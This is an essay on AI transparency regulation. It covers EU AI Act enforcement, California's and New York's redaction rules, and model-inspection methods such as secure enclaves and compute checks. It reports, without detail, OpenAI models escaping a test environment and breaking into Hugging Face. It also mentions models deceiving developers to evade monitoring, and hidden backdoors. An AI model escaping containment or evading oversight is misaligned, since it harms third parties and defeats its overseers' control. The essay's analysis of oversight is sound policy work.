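The Commission's powers to enforce the rules against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

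The AI Office already had an urgent case. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". OpenAI did file a serious incident report.

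Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to file the report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that breaks into a company but does little damage may cause none of these. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the duty applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that it did, but that future incidents could fall outside it. A later security incident, known as RubyGems, may already have done so. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on it. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but informal contact gives the company more say than a formal report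 would over what it describes and when.

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. (Mätzler's firm represents such providers.) According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

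The word "simple" probably matters, because for AI products the Omnibus defines a simple request as one that a company need not answer, although it risks a fine for a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar first step for models. If a company ignores one request, the Commission can send another, and the company then faces a fine for not replying. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so the Commission may be choosing to start gently.

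The Commission's tone soon hardened. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

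By late November the AI Office had asked both companies for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms these questions and says that the panel contributed some of its own. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can fine a company that does not reply, whereas the US congressman Greg Casar could only write again when Anthropic did not answer a similar question from him.

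This power may not cover the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say its research exemption excludes testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A model that escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real company fits neither description well. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could ask about a model's risks once it is on sale but would have a weaker claim to details of what went wrong in the laboratory.

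### The abandoned American reporting rule

The United States planned a narrower system. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty would have covered anyone training or planning to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers would have reported their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters would have reported the clusters' locations and computing power.

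The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September. Developers would have reported every quarter on current activities and any planned for the next six months. The bureau could have sent follow-up questions.

The confidentiality rules were stricter than in Europe. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully discloses information that a company submitted with a request for confidential treatment can go to prison for up to a year. The information stays secret unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. That exception would not obviously have let an official publish a finding because consumers needed it, and the plan had no equivalent of the EU's public summaries. Casual leaks would have been less likely, but the public would have had almost no information for judging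 the department.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the duty it had created, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The bureau never finalized its proposal. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but changing the AI Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states, as it did for the Omnibus.

### Leaks and hackers

Giving a regulator secret information creates another copy that can be stolen or leaked. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems while it was reviewing Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, and had accessed documents from the companies' application. Some of the stolen material appeared online within weeks, and the agency found that the thieves had altered some emails in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft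 linked to China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then secretary of the Commerce Department, which was to receive the American AI reports. Insiders also leak information, as in 2014, when findings from a US energy regulator's confidential study of the grid's weak points reached the press.

Drug companies kept giving the agency full applications after the theft because they could not sell medicines in the EU without doing so. So one leak need not destroy a system of confidential submission, at least where companies cannot avoid using it. The harm from a leak is a harder problem, and it depends on what is stolen. A stolen compute figure might help a competitor a little, but a stolen description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help someone cause serious harm, and stolen weights could not be recovered.

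Regulators can limit the damage from a breach by collecting less. The AI Office does not need to store weights if it can test a model through an interface, and Article 78's rules on necessity and deletion also limit what it may collect and keep. The larger number of people with access is a weakness. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* notes that each expert has signed a declaration of confidentiality, which may deter careless talk but does not secure an expert's laptop. The risk of a breach is a strong reason to keep weights and attack methods out of government files, but a much weaker reason to withhold test scores, incident reports or compute totals.

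### A small staff and unverified claims

A regulator may also receive more information than it can use. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff in the months before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds. They must handle frameworks, Model Reports, incidents and answers to formal requests from companies that employ far more specialists. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of a single point of contact for enforcing the Act, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

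Having only forty people is less of a problem, however, when so few companies build frontier models. The AI Office can borrow expertise from the scientific panel, as it did when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also pay outside evaluators.

Checking whether a document is true takes more work than reading it. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about compute and test results. This is the more serious form of the objection, because extra staff who only read reports would still miss gaps like the one in Anthropic's filters. Article 92 gives the AI Office the right to test models, but the steps the Office has made public so far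 are requests for information.

### Whether the regulator acted

Outsiders can observe even less. In August the Commission would not say which companies had received its requests, and five leading developers did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In September the Commission declined to tell the German outlet heise which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. By late November it had named OpenAI and Anthropic on its website and listed what it had asked them. The public now knows the questions, but not whether the answers were complete or satisfied the AI Office.

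People in the EU can ask for the AI Office's documents under a 2001 regulation on public access, which covers the whole Commission. The Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester could therefore argue that a safety finding should be released despite a valid claim of secrecy, but that argument is hard to win. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing the files of a cartel case would do harm, without examining each document. The requester then has to rebut the presumption without having seen the file. The Commission could well claim the same presumption for AI investigations. Its case would be strongest while an investigation is open and weaker for a finished evaluation of a model that millions of people use.

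Defenders of confidentiality can reply that the public does not need the files to judge the regulator. The AI Office could publish how many requests it sent, how many companies answered on time, how many models it tested and what changes it ordered, without revealing any secrets. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, already provide for public declarations of interest and a public list of members. People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, although the AI Office keeps those reports confidential too.

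This reply works better against a regulator that does nothing than against one that is too lenient. A count of requests would reveal inaction, but to detect leniency, someone would have to compare what the company disclosed with what the AI Office then did. Companies have good reason to challenge an excessive fine and can do so at the Court of Justice, but hardly anyone else can bring a case because a fine was too low or was never imposed. An independent auditor with access to the files could make the comparison, but the AI Office must delete data once it no longer needs them. Deletion protects companies from later leaks but could leave an auditor with little to examine.

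## Publishing safety documents with redactions: California and New York

In the EU, the regulator sees a developer's full safety documents and the public sees at most a shortened version. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) instead requires developers to publish their documents, but it lets them decide what to remove and does not require them to show the state what they removed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a third such law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

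The approach comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in which Bommasani and colleagues called for an ethos of "trust but verify". In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, announced in July 2025 that SB 53 would draw on the report's recommendations (press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Companies would write their own safety rules, since they have much of the expertise, and the government would check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) adds that the law should produce evidence for later laws to build on.

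California's SB 53, as enacted, relies more on trust than on verification. The July draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text requires none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that, without required audits, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

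### What SB 53 makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a transparency report.

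The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also follow the framework or risk a fine, whereas before SB 53 a company that broke its own safety policy risked only its reputation.

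The company must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model. Much of the report is routine information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

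California does not specify how low these risks must be or how much detail a summary must contain. It also does not require companies to publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law covers a model close to the threshold. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, taking into account whether anyone but the developer can verify who is covered.

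### What a company may remove

A developer may redact a published document where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, so it can shorten an explanation that would reveal the secret. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

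SB 53 does not require the company to send the unredacted version to the state. The company must keep it for five years, a rule that makes most sense if someone may want the text later. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate, and the best reason might be in the redacted passage.

The law sets some limits on redaction. A document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not a "compliant document", and publishing a non-compliant one is a violation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a reassuring test result and redacted an alarming one might break that rule even if the redacted result contained a genuine trade secret.

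Not writing something down is a simpler way to keep it from the public than redacting it. The duties to justify a redaction and keep the original apply only to text that the company has written and then removed. Hattingh notes that developers have considerable freedom to choose what goes into a framework and how to phrase it. Because the transparency report consists largely of summaries, a company can also leave out the details of an awkward test without marking the omission.

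### What goes to the state in confidence

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to it within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

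- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

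A thief who copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone would therefore not trigger a report, even though the theft could not be undone.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This may be the only regular information the state gets about models that never go on sale, but it is again a summary written by the company.

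All these reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA, whether or not they contain anything sensitive. The legislature's stated reason was that the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired flaw, but a weaker one for withholding the fact that a particular company had an incident two years ago.

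The state will produce summaries in place of the reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information on the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. So few companies build frontier models that the office will find it hard to keep them anonymous without saying very little. If only one company reports an incident in a year, almost any useful detail could identify that company.

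The office and the attorney general may pass full incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A state legislator could therefore see the kind of details that Anthropic did not give US congressman Greg Casar, but only if officials decide to share them.

### Whistleblowers and fines

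An employee who knows what was redacted can tell the attorney general. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or contractually silence a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This new protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company, but not to journalists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what they have done about the report.

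A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing this definition. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place and confirms that other staff can use it to report violations. But an engineer who works on training data and learns of a hidden test result would have to know that this older law applies.

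Only the attorney general can sue over violations of the Act, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each. A member of the public who doubts a redaction can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the company under the Act.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced nearly the whole text with one based on SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, grounds for redaction, and duties to justify a redaction and keep the original for five years. A new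 office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Content of the framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Sending the framework to the state | No provision | The office may require it by rule |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company knows, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
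| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the company specifies | Quarterly, or as the company and the office agree |
| Ownership | Nothing required | Private companies list holders of 5% or more |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection | Nothing in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual report by the state | January 2027 | January 2028 |

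New York will generally receive more information than California, and sooner. Both states may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme instead, but New York still requires a copy of each report. In New York, large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years and pay the costs of the state's office, so that office should depend less on the state budget than California's does.

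However, New York's amendments removed the state's right to ask for unredacted copies. The version that Hochul first signed required developers to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Hattingh, writing before Hochul signed that version, noted that the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the copy. The amended Act provides only that the new office "may consider" extra requirements, including that companies send it their frameworks, and does not specify whether those copies would be unredacted.

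The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's public-records law, but it does not mention frameworks. If a rule required companies to give the office full copies of their frameworks, the office would probably have to rely on that law's general trade-secret exemption to keep them confidential, which would give companies a weaker guarantee than they have for incident reports.

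### How much the frameworks say

Redaction matters less if the original text was vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and reasons for each score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

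The review measured whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. Its benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and scoring involved judgement. The low scores therefore do not mean that the companies did only a fifth of what safety requires. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Much of what was missing was therefore feasible, because a competitor had already promised it.

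The reviewers also found wording that would be hard to enforce. Companies often said they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", without saying who would decide. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without the clear justification that SB 53 now requires for material changes.

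The review predates SB 53's entry into force, and companies may have improved their frameworks since. But the law also gives them a reason to stay vague. A company can be fined if it promises to pause training when a model passes a stated test score and then carries on, but if it only promises to take appropriate action, it can nearly always say that it did. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

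### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached its own framework by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this level required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

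OpenAI denied any breach. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

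Publication worked here to some extent, since a small outside group could compare a public promise with a public report and find an apparent mismatch. It could not settle whether OpenAI had broken the promise, for two reasons unrelated to redactions. If OpenAI's reading is right, the answer depends on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI holds the best evidence on that. If the Midas Project's reading is right, a court would still have to decide whether a company can breach a commitment that it worded ambiguously.

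The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since shown wider interest in the companies. On 30 September, Cheng (2026) quoted him in *Rob Bonta* as saying his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### An incident outside the law

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. It fell outside the rules because of how the state defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, and exploiting a software flaw to escape a test environment is not obviously deception.

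*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and strengthen their own security throughout development.

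Darren Kimura, the head of a company that makes AI control systems, warned that the cost of these measures could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the measures might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). As both outlets describe it, the proposal would not change the rules on redaction.

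### Hattingh's two criticisms

Hattingh wrote in September 2025, before either governor had signed. The first criticism was that a company can validly redact information vital to safety, because the bills put trade secrets ahead of the public's interest in every case. This is true of both final laws, since neither makes redaction depend on whether the public needs the information. Hattingh adds that a general description is sometimes not enough to judge a risk, and that outsiders may need databases or even the model's weights.

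California requires less detail than New York. Some of the bills would have required specific details of test procedures, but SB 53 as enacted requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" its assessments. A Californian developer with a secret test can often comply by describing it in a sentence, without redacting anything. Readers then learn as little as they would from a redacted document, and have no marked gap to ask about. New York requires frameworks to be described "in detail", so companies there may have to redact more, but readers will at least know that something is missing.

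The second criticism, that nobody tests doubtful claims of secrecy, applies fully to California, which has no procedure for reviewing redactions. Whether it applies to New York depends on whether the new office asks for full frameworks. Hattingh warned that even a right to see the original would achieve little if no official had to use it and the law did not say what should happen next. Neither statute contains either of the article's remedies, a public-interest exception and a procedure for contesting redactions.

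### The case for letting companies redact

Companies have good reasons to want the power to redact. SB 53 requires them to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and a full description would help a thief. A detailed account of how a safeguard detects requests for help with weapons could show people how to evade it. The developer usually understands these dangers better than an official would, and it must publish the report by release day, which leaves little time for a review beforehand.

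Some of the information also belongs to others. Martinez (2025) notes that developers license material from third parties and work with outside evaluators, often under confidentiality agreements, and may have to choose between breaking a contract and breaking the law. This worry is reasonable because SB 53 lets a company protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but does not mention a partner's. To protect a partner's secrets, the company would have to find another ground, such as a duty under general trade-secret law. Martinez also notes that companies may redact only the documents they publish, not those they send to the state.

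Another advantage of California's approach is that the state cannot leak unredacted frameworks it does not hold. But an official could visit the company's offices to read test results and the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, without taking a copy that could leak.

The best argument for redaction is that a developer required to publish every word of its framework would write a shorter one. The SaferAI scores suggest that many frameworks already contain few commitments. When a company marks its redactions, readers at least know that something is missing, and the company must keep the original text. But a company that expects officials to read the original may also write less, since both states can fine it for failing to do what it wrote. Stricter review of redactions would therefore achieve little unless the law also set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

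## Inspecting models and computing power without taking copies

Even a safety document with no redactions is a company's own account of its model. An inspector can often check that account without taking away anything secret. The inspector has to use the model to find out whether it can help someone attack a computer network, but does not need a copy of it. Records of how many chips ran, and for how long, may be enough to check how much computing power was used to train the model.

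### How much the inspector sees

The least intrusive method is to send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer would. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls this black-box access. A working attack proves that the model can do something, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the inspector can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

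Test results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model may use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the institute had set the limit below that, it would have concluded that none of the models could complete the attack.

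According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a developer investigating an incident can examine the model's weights and training records, but an outside regulator typically cannot. The regulator can try to reproduce what the model did, but needs the developer's cooperation to find out why.

Inspectors learn more about what a model can do by testing it without its safeguards, because commercial models refuse many dangerous requests and a refusal does not show whether the model could have complied. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to follow instructions without refusing. Testing this version shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, but inspectors also need to test the version with safeguards to learn how dangerous the product is.

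Reviewers can learn from internal documents and staff how a company reached its conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The risk report under review relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR tried to mark each of its own conclusions that drew on such evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust. But documents and interviews cannot reveal a problem the company has overlooked, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

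A company may let an inspector read its most valuable material, but only on its own premises. American courts have long used this arrangement in software disputes. The owner puts the source code on a computer without an internet connection, and the other side's experts may take only limited notes. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed to examine its training data in a similar way.

A reading room suits code, test logs and the record of a decision to release a model. It suits training data less well, because nobody can read trillions of words. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for sharing sensitive data, describes an alternative in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. The paper examines whether an outsider could check a model's training data for knowledge of particular biological agents without being able to read the data. Neither method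 shows that the company has disclosed everything, or that the code on the screen is the code that trained the model.

The deepest access lets an inspector examine the weights on the company's own machines. The inspector can measure the model's internal activity as it answers, or alter that activity and see what changes. This could help find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Questioning the model alone does not reliably detect backdoors. Even with access to the weights, the inspector cannot be certain, because nobody can yet determine a model's intentions from them.

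*Frontier AI Auditing* found that access beyond ordinary queries was rare in January 2026 and depended on the developer's discretion. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that the few evaluators who get the weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, and some are its employees.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An inspector who works on the company's machines usually has to reveal the test to the company. If the questions then end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this by running the test on its own computers, but then the developer has to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out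 that weights cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and that governments increasingly treat their theft as a matter of national security.

A secure enclave can solve this problem. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign a hash of the software inside the enclave, which would reveal any change to it. Anyone can check the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. A private test then works as follows:

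1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a computer with an enclave. The only special power this gives the renter is to switch the computer off.
2. The enclave issues a signed hash of its software. Each side compares it with the hash of the software it expects.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a dummy model or dummy questions, so that the other can write compatible code.
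4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and the scoring code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, and a tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test.
7. The enclave sends the results to whomever the two sides have chosen, then shuts down and erases its memory.

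Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have found flaws in several generations of enclaves, so a developer with very valuable weights also has to believe that the current generation is secure.

### Three trials of enclaves

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so nothing in the trial was really secret. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. People spent the rest agreeing on the code and approving it, even though everyone was on the same call. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a company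 would want to hide.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Their Amazon enclave could not use graphics chips (GPUs), which run AI models much faster than ordinary processors. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and the cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80. Most of the increase came from using an ordinary processor, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The model also had to be compressed to fit, so the audit tested a slightly different model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

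With most outside tests, the company might sell a different model from the one it submitted. To address this, the design has the enclave publish a signed record that links the hash of the model to the hash of the test and the result. If the company later serves customers from an enclave as well, those customers can check that they are using the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on suitable GPUs could cut the overhead to as little as five times, but using them for every customer would still be expensive.

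Google carried out the first test in which both sides had real secrets, and announced it in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are not public. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and came from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

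The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown. This is far better than the Amazon result, but the model was small enough to fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it would have to run in an enclave that spans a dozen or more GPUs, which the pilot did not attempt.

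The guarantee was also weaker than the seven steps suggest. AVERI went ahead knowing that some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so outsiders could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved operations. They also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than a fully independent check would require. A government that wants to test a model with classified questions would probably insist on using another company's cloud or its own.

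### Checking a declared compute figure

For compute, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act and accepts any method that a provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

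Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers documented its training openly, makes a good example. *Apertus* (2025) declares 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the version with 70 billion parameters, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The training took about 6 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 4,096 chips running for 61 days. An inspector who had only the chip records and the manufacturer's specifications could check the figure like this:

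| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,096 chips × 5.27 million seconds | 2.16 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds |
| × 989 trillion operations per second | 2.14 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at full speed |
| Declared total ÷ total at full speed | 32% utilisation |

A utilisation of 32% is believable, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for one another. But the same chips would have crossed the EU threshold at 47% utilisation, and the Commission assumes 50% in its examples. The chip records therefore support the declared figure but do not prove that the model was below the threshold.

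The inspector can settle the question with a second method. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, within 7% of the declared figure. For a secret model, the inspector would need to confirm the parameter and token counts on site, but would not need the training code.

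Chip records are enough when a model is far from the threshold. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly or entirely on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only about 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

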